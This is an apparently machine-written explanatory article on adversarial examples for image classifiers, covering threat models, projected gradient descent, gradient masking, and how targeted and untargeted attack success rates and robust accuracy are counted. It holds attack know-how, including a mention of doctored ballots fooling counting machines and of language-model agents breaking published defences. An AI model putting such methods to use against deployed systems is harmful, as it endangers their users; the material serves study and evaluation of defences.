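# Attack success rate for adversarial examples: targeted success and robust accuracy under different threat models

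## What is an adversarial example, and what can an attacker want?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. The textbook case is a photograph altered too faintly for a person to notice, which an image classifier then mislabels. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013. They usually score an attack by its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. That goal may be any error or one particular error, and an attack that nearly always causes some error may seldom cause a particular one.

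A classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. The list has ten labels for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, and 1,000 for ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. A neural network classifier first computes one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The network predicts the label with the highest number.

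Suppose the logits for a photograph of a cat are 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "lynx" and 0.3 for "truck". An attacker who wants any error only has to close the 0.8 gap between "cat" and "lynx". An attacker who wants "truck" has to close a 4.7 gap with "cat" and also raise "truck" above "lynx".

The changes to the input have to be small, and "small" needs a measure. To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, each giving the intensity of a pixel (or of one of its three colour channels) on a scale from 0 to 1. Write $x$ for the original image, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the perturbation. Two measures dominate:

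$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows every value to change at once by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a distance of 1 in both norms. An L2 limit of 1 therefore allows the large change to one value but not the small change to every value, while an L-infinity limit of 8/255 does the reverse.

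In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. They also concede that no norm perfectly measures what looks similar to a person. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess.

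### The threat model

A claim that a classifier resists attack means little until someone specifies which attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without one, a defence is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

The least demanding attack is untargeted, which succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong label. If $C(x')$ is the predicted label and $y$ is the true one, this means $C(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only when $C(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong label the attacker chose beforehand. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted success, but not vice versa. The difference matters most when there are many labels and some are similar. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*,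 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that it is unclear how meaningful an error is when an ImageNet classifier mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman, and they chose random target labels for their ImageNet attacks.

Sometimes an attacker benefits from only one kind of error. Someone who writes malware wants a detector to label it benign, and gains nothing when the detector flags a harmless program. With only two labels, each input has just one wrong label, so causing any error is the same as causing a chosen one. The attacker's goal instead determines which inputs count, in this case the malicious programs.

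In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who prints ballots on which some bubbles look empty to the voter but are read as marked by the counting machine. Under their assumptions about blank and spoiled ballots, misreading one doctored bubble in ten is enough to turn a two-point defeat into a half-point win in a hypothetical two-candidate race. That 10% success rate would look low in most papers on image classifiers.

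Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and its parameters and knows how any defence works. In a query attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers to submitted inputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) separates query attacks that use the model's scores from the harder ones that use only the predicted label. A transfer attack doesn't need to query the target. The attacker computes adversarial examples on a substitute model, perhaps one trained on the same data, and relies on them often fooling other models too.

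Attacks take more work when the attacker has no access to the model. Carlini and colleagues estimate that white-box attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 take under 100 or 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and they consider more than 100,000 queries normal for attacks without access. They still want defenders to assume that the attacker knows the defence, since design secrets tend to leak. This assumption is close to literally true for ballot counters, because voluntary US federal guidelines ask vendors to publish how their machines classify a mark.

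For image classifiers, an attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm and a number $\epsilon$. The attacker may use any $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. An attack that exceeds the budget may be informative, but it doesn't refute a defence that was only claimed to work within it. The budget is also a simplification, since malware, for example, only has to remain harmful and need not stay close to the original file in any norm. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but defend them on the grounds that a model which fails under this restriction will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

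### How projected gradient descent searches

Even a small budget allows far too many images to try one by one, so a white-box attacker uses the network's derivatives to guide the search. The attacker starts with a loss function, which measures how badly the network is doing. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L(x, y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true label; the loss is large when that probability is small. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, while an attack holds them fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the image, how the loss would respond to a slight increase in that value.

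The fast gradient sign method, an early attack, takes a single step: it adds $\epsilon$ to each value in the image where the gradient of the loss is positive and subtracts $\epsilon$ where it is negative. The method takes little compute, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that it understated how vulnerable models are in the worst case. This happens because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current image, so one long step can overshoot.

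Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the standard test. For an L-infinity budget each step is

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, y)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest allowed one. (The procedure climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed.) For the L-infinity norm the projection is plain clipping. Take a pixel value that starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108, and if a step carries it to 110, the projection sets it back to 108. The attacker begins at a random point within the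 budget, runs a fixed number of steps, and often repeats the whole run from other starting points.

One change makes the attack targeted. The attacker puts the chosen label $t$ in place of $y$ and steps down the loss instead of up:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^{k}, t)\big).$$

An untargeted attack lowers the true label's probability without specifying which label should replace it, while a targeted attack raises the probability of a label the attacker has chosen. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each label's logit is that label's current probability, minus 1 if it is the label used in the loss (the true label in an untargeted attack, the chosen label in a targeted one).

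In the cat example, the probabilities are roughly 0.69 for "cat", 0.31 for "lynx" and 0.006 for "truck". The untargeted attack pushes "cat" down with weight 0.31, "lynx" up with weight 0.31 and "truck" up with weight 0.006, so it tends to move toward "lynx". An attack aimed at "truck" pushes "truck" up with weight 0.99 and the other two down. How far changes to the pixels can achieve these pushes depends on the network. Because neither attack is simply the reverse of the other, Carlini and colleagues recommend running both, and some of the stronger attacks used to estimate robust accuracy (the share of inputs that keep their true label under every allowed perturbation) build on that advice.

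The loss has many local peaks, and PGD can stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they did not rule out isolated higher peaks that PGD misses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

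### Why a failed attack proves little

PGD relies on gradients to guide it toward adversarial examples. A defence can make these gradients unhelpful without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. The attack then fails and accuracy under attack stays high, even though the model is no safer than before.

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. With a compression model called Hyperprior in front of an ImageNet classifier, clean accuracy (the share of unaltered images that get their true label) was 78.73%. Under white-box PGD with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 78.84%. Yet when an attacker unaware of the defence ran PGD on the bare classifier, accuracy fell to 48.76%. The white-box result is suspicious because an attacker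 who knows more should never do worse. When they replaced Hyperprior's gradients with random noise, PGD did about as badly as it had with the real ones.

They then built an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They trained a second network to imitate the compression, sent images through the real defence, and took the gradients from the imitation. This attack reduced accuracy to 0.98%.

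Masking can also occur without a defence. Mahmood and colleagues trained ordinary networks to tell marked bubbles from blank ones, and some returned a probability of exactly 1.0 for the true label. The derivative above subtracts 1 from this probability, which gives zero. In one network, all 1,000 bubbles they tested gave a zero gradient at the first step, so PGD had no direction to follow. Switching to a loss based on the differences between logits allowed the attack to proceed.

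Athalye and colleagues list symptoms that should make an evaluator doubt the attack before trusting the defence. For instance, one-step attacks may beat iterative ones, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. An attack with no limit on how much it can change the image is broken if it ever fails, because it could simply replace the image with a picture of something else. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on spoiled gradients. They got past six of those completely and the seventh in part. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on PGD's own adversarial examples, showed none of the symptoms.

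Defenders learned to run adaptive attacks themselves, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and brought the accuracy of every one well below what had been claimed. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without rethinking it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Results from early 2025 suggest that this is slightly too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that their best language-model agents could break 13% to 21% of real defences unaided.

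All these reversals were possible because a failed search doesn't prove that there are no adversarial examples, only that this search, with these settings, found none. The settings can matter a great deal. Räber and colleagues also tested a compression model that reconstructs more realistic images, and whose robustness they consider partly genuine. At a budget of 4/255, its accuracy was 36.10% after ten steps of PGD, 20.84% after a hundred and 19.22% after four hundred. Stopping at ten steps would have given nearly double the final figure, and a better attack might lower it further. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

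A mathematical proof can show that no allowed perturbation changes the label of a given input. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that such proofs cover only the specific inputs checked, and that verifying an arbitrary network of even modest size was often infeasible. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defence yet satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, scalability and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed systems face.

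## What exactly does each metric count?

Accuracy under attack and robust accuracy both give the share of inputs that get their true label, but they differ in how many altered versions of each input have to pass. Suppose an evaluator has $N$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and an attack returns one altered input $x_i'$ for each. Write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a function that equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then

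$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{attack}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') = y_i],$$

$$A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\| \le \epsilon\big].$$

Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack each depend on one prediction per test input, while robust accuracy counts an input only if the model correctly classifies every version of it within the perturbation budget. Those versions include the unaltered input and anything an attack returns while staying within the budget, so robust accuracy cannot exceed either of the other two.

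An evaluator who has run several attacks can get a tighter estimate of robust accuracy by counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose the model classifies 450 of 1,000 images correctly under each of two attacks, but only 300 correctly under both. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%, although either attack alone would have given 45%.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, write the complement of robust accuracy as a worst-case risk:

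$$1 - A_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[C(x+\delta) \neq y]\Big].$$

Here the average is over the whole distribution of inputs, which a test set only samples. The test inputs have to be new to the network. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier result on CIFAR-10 in which a network's accuracy under attack was 97% on its training images but 47% on test images.

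Because of the maximum in the formula, an image counts as a failure if any allowed perturbation fools the classifier, whether half of them do or only one in a billion. This is appropriate when an attacker searches for perturbations that work, but it can mislead when perturbations are random. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical scans from imperfect equipment. It might withstand every perturbation on 80% of scans and still misread many of the rest because of ordinary noise. They would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if it could resist a deliberate attack on far fewer scans.

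### Three outcomes of one targeted attack

Now give each input a target label $t_i$ that differs from its true label $y_i$. After the attack the classifier's prediction is the true label, the chosen label or some other wrong label. Nothing else can happen, so the shares add up to one:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') = y_i]}_{\text{accuracy under attack}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') = t_i]}_{\text{targeted success rate}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') \notin \{y_i, t_i\}]}_{\text{off-target error rate}} = 1.$$

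The untargeted success rate is the share of inputs that get any wrong label under attack, whether the target label or another one. It equals 1 minus accuracy under attack. An evaluator can also compute it for a targeted attack by counting every wrong label as a success.

In one example, a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack. The attacker assigns each image a target label and alters only the 900 correctly labeled images. The classifier then gives 450 images their true label, 150 their target label and 400 another wrong label. Over all 1,000 images, accuracy under attack is 45%, targeted success is 15% and off-target error is 40%.

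A reader who saw only the 15% targeted success rate and assumed all other predictions were correct would estimate accuracy under attack at 85%, nearly double the actual 45%. A targeted success rate of 15% is compatible with any accuracy from 85%, if there are no off-target errors, down to zero, if every input that isn't classified as the target gets some other wrong label. Conversely, an accuracy of 45% implies only that targeted success is at most 55%.

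An attack can miss its target label and still lower measured robustness. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines robustness separately for each ordered pair of labels, as the share of class $i$ inputs that still get label $i$ when an attacker pushes them toward label $j$. A classifier with $n$ labels has $n(n-1)$ such pairs, which makes 90 for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet. The paper treats the pairs separately because some errors are more harmful than others. A self-driving car that mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign does little harm, while the opposite mistake may cause a crash. But the measure counts any departure from the true label against the defence. If the attacker tries to get a stop sign classified as "yield" and the classifier outputs "speed limit", robustness for that pair falls even though the targeted attack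 failed.

### Which inputs go into the denominator

Every formula so far divides by all $N$ inputs. Published success rates often divide by something else, and it isn't always clear what. In their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) divide the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples. This definition doesn't specify whether the total includes inputs the model misclassified before the attack.

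In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) count over the whole dataset $D$. An attack succeeds on an input if the altered version gets a wrong label and stays within the budget:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{all}}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i') \neq y_i \text{ and } \|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon\big].$$

This denominator counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attack. In the example, an attack that changed nothing would score 10%. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that ranks attacks, uses the same convention. It sets robust accuracy to 1 minus the success rate and notes that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero.

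Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, want to separate the attack's work from the classifier's own errors. They therefore count only inputs that the classifier initially labels correctly, a set they call $D_{\text{corr}}$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corr}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{corr}}|}\sum_{x_i \in D_{\text{corr}}} \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') \neq y_i].$$

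When the success rate counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack, an attack that changes nothing scores zero. In the example, the model misclassifies 450 of the 900 initially correct images after the attack, so the rate is 50%. Over all 1,000 images the rate is 55%, because it includes the 100 that the model already got wrong.

A short calculation connects this rate to accuracy under attack. The classifier starts with $N \cdot A_{\text{clean}}$ correct inputs. The attack takes away a fraction $\text{ASR}_{\text{corr}}$ of them, which leaves $N \cdot A_{\text{clean}}(1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{corr}})$. Dividing by $N$ gives

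$$A_{\text{attack}} = A_{\text{clean}}\,(1 - \text{ASR}_{\text{corr}}).$$

For the 1,000 images, this gives $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The identity assumes that the evaluator attacks only the inputs the model initially classified correctly and counts the rest as errors. If the attack runs on every input, it may accidentally push a few misclassified ones onto their true label, which makes accuracy higher than the formula predicts. This probably explains why the compression defence that Räber and colleagues tested scored slightly higher under a failed PGD attack than on unaltered images.

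The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose one has a clean accuracy of 95% and an attack causes it to misclassify half of the images it initially got right, while another has a clean accuracy of 70% and misclassifies 40% of them under attack. The second classifier looks more robust by attack success rate on initially correct inputs (40% against 50%), but less robust by accuracy under attack (42% against 47.5%). An extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. It is right 10% of the time on a balanced test set with ten labels, and no attack can change its predictions, so the attack success rate on initially correct inputs is 0%, the best possible score for a defence.

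Targeted attacks need one more rule, because an input may already have the label that the attacker wants. For a target $j$, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude the inputs whose true label is $j$ as well as those that the classifier already labels $j$. Everything else stays in, including inputs with some other wrong label. If $N_j$ is the set that remains,

$$\text{ASR}_j = \frac{1}{|N_j|}\sum_{x_i \in N_j} \mathbf{1}[C(x_i') = j].$$

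In the example, where each image has its own target, suppose that 10 of the 100 initially wrong images already had their target label. Then the attack moved only 140 images to their targets, out of 990 that could have counted as new successes.

| Inputs in the denominator | Number | Success: any wrong label | Success: chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 1,000 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| Initially correct inputs | 900 | 50.0% | 15.6% |
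| Inputs not already given the target label | 990 | not used | 14.1% |

The 14.1% includes 90 initially misclassified images that the attacker in the example did not attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues would attack those as well, so their procedure might give a higher figure. For an accurate classifier, the three targeted rates differ little because few inputs are misclassified as the target class before the attack. The two untargeted rates diverge faster because one counts every initial error as a success and the other excludes it.

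A single targeted success rate also doesn't show which targets were chosen. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish the risk for one source class and one target, the average over all source classes for a fixed target, and the average over all pairs. They weight each class equally so that common classes don't dominate. They also report the hardest target separately, because an average can be high even when one label is hard to reach.

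### How far apart the two rates can be

Suppose an attacker could search the whole budget perfectly. How much would the untargeted success rate then reveal about the targeted one? Let the classifier have $K$ labels, and for each input let $r_i$ be the number of wrong labels that some allowed perturbation produces. This number lies between 0 and $K-1$. An input is robust exactly when $r_i = 0$, so the ideal untargeted success rate over all inputs is

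$$U = 1 - A_{\text{robust}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[r_i \ge 1].$$

For the targeted attack, draw each target at random from the $K-1$ wrong labels, all equally likely. A perfect search then succeeds on input $i$ with probability $r_i/(K-1)$, and the expected success rate is

$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{r_i}{K-1}.$$

A robust input adds nothing to either sum. A vulnerable one adds 1 to the sum for $U$, and something between $1/(K-1)$ and 1 to the sum for $T$. Averaging over all inputs gives

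$$\frac{U}{K-1} \le T \le U.$$

The two rates are equal when the attacker can push every vulnerable input to every wrong label. $T$ is at its lower limit when the attacker can push each vulnerable input to only one wrong label. With two labels the limits coincide, as they did for the malware detector. With ten labels and no robust inputs, $T$ can be anywhere from 11.1% to 100%. With 1,000 labels, an attacker who can fool the classifier on every image may reach a randomly chosen target label in as few as $1/999$ of attempts, or about 0.1%.

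The lower limit on the targeted success rate $T$ requires targets to be chosen at random. If the attacker wants the same label for every image and no image can reach it, $T$ is zero regardless of the untargeted success rate $U$. If the attacker can pick the easiest wrong label for each image, $T = U$.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) measured both targeted and untargeted success by trying every target. The attack could change one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by any amount. It searched for that pixel using only the probabilities that the network returned, by differential evolution, a method that maintains a population of candidate changes and keeps the better ones. Each of 500 images received nine targeted attacks, one per wrong label, and counted as an untargeted success if at least one of them worked. On one network, the targeted rate $T$ was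 19.82% and the untargeted rate was 68.71%. With ten labels, that untargeted rate only limits $T$ to between 7.6% and 68.7%.

Multiplying the ratio of the two rates, $T/U$, by $K-1$ gives the average number of wrong labels the attack can produce for a vulnerable input, which for this network is about 2.6 out of nine. When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels to change, the figure rose to about 4.2. These labels were far from random. Cats were much easier to turn into dogs than into automobiles, so an attacker who chose "dog" as the target for every cat would have reported a higher targeted rate with the same search.

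Su and colleagues ran a similar experiment on the original CIFAR-10 test images and obtained much lower rates, 3.56% targeted and 22.67% untargeted for the same type of network. This time they used only images that the network had classified correctly, which changed the denominator. The images were also less noisy, the search was shorter and they had slightly modified the network, so the lower rates can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

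### Why measured rates can break the limits

The derivation assumes that an attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Real attacks miss some, and they may miss more with one goal than with another. Measured targeted success can therefore exceed measured untargeted success, which is impossible for perfect attacks over the same inputs and budget.

The saturated networks that Mahmood and colleagues trained on ballot bubbles show how this could happen. There are only two labels, so targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. Untargeted PGD with cross-entropy made no progress on these networks because its gradient was zero. If the attacker instead uses the other label in the loss, the derivative with respect to that label's logit is close to −1. A targeted attack therefore has a nonzero gradient to pass back through the network, and may succeed where the untargeted attack's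 success rate is zero.

The lower limit can also fail. A targeted search may miss its target label even when that label is reachable, or it may produce a different wrong label. Su and colleagues call the second outcome a semi-successful attack and do not count it as a targeted success. If an evaluator counts it as an untargeted success, $U$ rises but $T$ doesn't. Their method avoids this by computing both rates from the same nine searches and ignoring off-target errors. The counting argument then applies to the labels the attack found, so the limits hold however poor the search is.

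A direct untargeted search on the original CIFAR-10 images had success rates of 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% against three networks, compared with 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33% from combining the targeted searches. The differences are small, and some may be due to sampling, since one set of rates comes from 500 images and the other from 300.

Chance affects the targeted success rate more when there are many labels. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels, every image has exactly one wrong label within reach, and an ideal attacker tries one random target for each of 1,000 images. On average, the attacker would succeed about once. In roughly 37% of such experiments, the attacker would never succeed, and the evaluator would report a targeted success rate of 0% for a classifier whose robust accuracy is also 0%.

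### What the altered input should be compared with

All of the accuracies above compare the prediction for the altered input with the true label of the original. This is a choice. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using several definitions of an adversarial example, often without saying which. Write $c(x)$ for the true label of any input $x$, including an altered one. The definitions are:

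- Prediction change: $C(x') \neq C(x)$. The classifier changes its answer, whether or not the first answer was right.
- Error region: $C(x') \neq c(x')$. The classifier is wrong about the altered input as it now stands.
- Corrupted instance: $C(x') \neq c(x)$. The classifier fails to recover the true label of the original.

The definitions all agree if the classifier labels the original correctly, so that $C(x) = c(x)$, and the alteration doesn't change the true label, so that $c(x') = c(x)$. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider this normal in image classification, where the altered picture still looks the same to a person. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also treat the definitions as nearly equivalent for accurate classifiers and small budgets.

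Prediction change and corrupted instance can give different results when the classifier is initially wrong. Under prediction change, an attack that corrects a mistake counts as a success. A classifier that always gives the same label also counts as perfectly robust under prediction change, however often it is wrong, which is partly why Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance definition for their overall metric. Prediction change has the advantage of needing no true labels. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues included misclassified images and treated each network's own prediction as the true label. Their 68.71% is therefore closer to a rate of changed predictions than to an error rate, and subtracting it from 100% does not give accuracy under attack.

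The error-region definition differs from the other two when the alteration changes the correct label. If the budget is large enough to turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a truck, a perfect classifier will answer "truck". The other two definitions count that answer as a failure, but the error-region definition counts it as correct, so under it no attack on a perfect classifier can succeed.

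Prediction change can also miss errors. Diochnos and colleagues analyse a simple problem in which inputs are random strings of bits and the true label is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true label depends on four bits, but the classifier has learned to require those four and 36 irrelevant ones. In a random string, about 20 of the 40 bits are 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to change the classifier's output to "yes". It therefore looks very robust when measured by prediction change. But flipping only the zeros among the four relevant bits makes the true label "yes", while the classifier almost always still outputs "no", which is now wrong. They prove that reaching an error takes at most five flips on average. The corrupted-instance definition also misses this error, because it compares the output with the original label.

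Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region definition in general. But as Wang and colleagues point out, it is hard to apply in practice because a test set has labels for the original inputs, and usually nobody has labelled the altered ones. Evaluators use the original label instead and assume the budget is small enough that the correct label stays the same.

Under every definition, a targeted attack must make the classifier predict the target label $t$, but the definitions differ on which targets are allowed. The prediction-change definition excludes the label the classifier already gives the original input, while the corrupted-instance definition excludes the original's true label. For each target, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave out inputs that are already classified as $t$ and inputs whose true label is $t$, so every success they count satisfies both definitions.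 A success is also an error on the altered input only if the alteration hasn't turned that input into a genuine example of $t$.

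## How much harder is it to force a chosen label than any wrong one?

A targeted attack needs at least as large a change to the input as the best possible untargeted attack, because reaching the chosen label is one way to cause an error. To measure how much larger the change has to be, researchers often look for the smallest change that works on each image instead of fixing a budget. Let $d_i(t)$ be the smallest change, in some norm, that makes the classifier give image $i$ the label $t$. The smallest change that causes any error is then the minimum of $d_i(t)$ over all wrong labels. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the highest possible success rate for target $t$ is the fraction of images for which $d_i(t) \le \epsilon$.

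### How the target is picked

Carlini and Wagner reported results for three ways of choosing the target label. In the average case, they picked the target at random from the wrong labels. In the best case, they attacked every wrong label and kept the one that needed the smallest change. In the worst case, they kept the one that needed the largest change. The best case amounts to an untargeted attack by exhaustive search, and they describe ordinary untargeted attacks as a faster but often less accurate way to get the same result.

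With a fixed budget, a perfect best-case attack succeeds at the ideal untargeted rate $U$, and a perfect average-case attack succeeds at the random-target rate $T$, both from the previous section. The success rate of a perfect worst-case attack is the share of images for which the attacker can force each of the wrong labels.

Some evaluators instead choose the least-likely label, the one the classifier gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image. In the cat example this would be "truck". This takes only one attack per image, whereas the worst case takes one for every wrong label. The least-likely label is usually a hard target, but not always the hardest, because a label's starting probability doesn't determine how fast that probability rises as the pixels change. The two rules are easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner label their hardest ImageNet results "least likely", but they describe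 trying 100 random target labels and keeping the hardest.

The rule for choosing the target can greatly change an attack's success rate. Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, a set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, with as large a step as needed. It succeeded on 100% of images in the best case, 42% in the average case and 0% in the worst case. The average corresponds to reaching about 3.8 of the nine wrong labels for a typical image. On ImageNet, the same method succeeded on 100% of images when any error counted, 2% with random targets and none with the hardest targets. A reader who sees only a 42% success rate can't tell whether the attack is weak or the targets were difficult.

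### Distances for easy, random and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks reached the target on every image under all three rules. They counted a success however large the change was, so the difference between the rules appears only in the distances. For the L2 norm, their attack searches for a perturbation that makes this sum small:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{j\ne t} Z_j(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big),$$

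where $Z_j$ is the logit for label $j$. The second term is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest of the others, and it falls to zero once the target catches up. The number $c$ sets how much the attack cares about reaching the target compared with keeping the change small. The attack repeats the search with different values of $c$ and looks for the smallest one that still reaches the target.

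These are the mean distances they reported in 2016 for networks without any defence, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Dataset and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
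| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

In Carlini and Wagner's attacks on an ImageNet network, forcing a random label took three times the L2 distance of forcing the easiest one, and forcing the hardest took about seven times. In the L-infinity norm, the ratios were only 1.5 and 2.5. The attack had to change an average of 48 pixels to cause any error, 410 to force a random label and 5,200 to force the hardest, which is more than 100 times as many as for any error. How much harder it is to force a chosen label therefore depends on how the evaluator measures change, even for one network.

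The CIFAR-10 figures also need a correction. The network was only about 80% accurate, and Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images, including those it misclassified. A misclassified image already has a wrong label, so its best-case distance is zero. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros, the mean best-case distance for the rest was about 0.21, and the mean distance for a random target was roughly 1.6 times that, rather than the 1.9 times calculated from the table. On ImageNet, they used only images that the network had classified correctly.

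In both norms, the ratios grow from MNIST to ImageNet. Larger images may make a chosen label relatively harder to reach, but the two datasets also differ in their number of labels, their pictures and the networks used. ImageNet has 100 times as many labels as MNIST, and more labels generally mean a closer easiest target and a farther hardest one. Separating out the effect of image size would require keeping the pictures and labels the same and changing only the resolution.

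### Does the gap shrink as images get larger?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did this with three image datasets. VegSeed contains 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 contains 30 kinds of food, and ResynthDB contains pictures from ten AI image generators, where the classifier has to identify which generator made each picture. They shrank the originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. A colour image has three values per pixel, so the number of input values $n$ rises about 39-fold, from 12,288 to 480,000.

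They used four architectures. MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks pre-trained on ImageNet. The fourth puts a small classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI. Each architecture came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compressed the image as a JPEG before classifying it, and one that denoised the image first. With three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single resolution.

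Their attack is PGD with a budget so large that the projection has no effect. It takes small steps and stops as soon as it succeeds, which gives an estimate of the smallest change needed for each image. They express this change as mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to all values:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\delta_j^2 = \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{n}.$$

For each network, they then find the MSE at which the attack succeeds on 90% of the images. Most of their comparisons use the network they call the most robust at each resolution, the one with the highest untargeted MSE.

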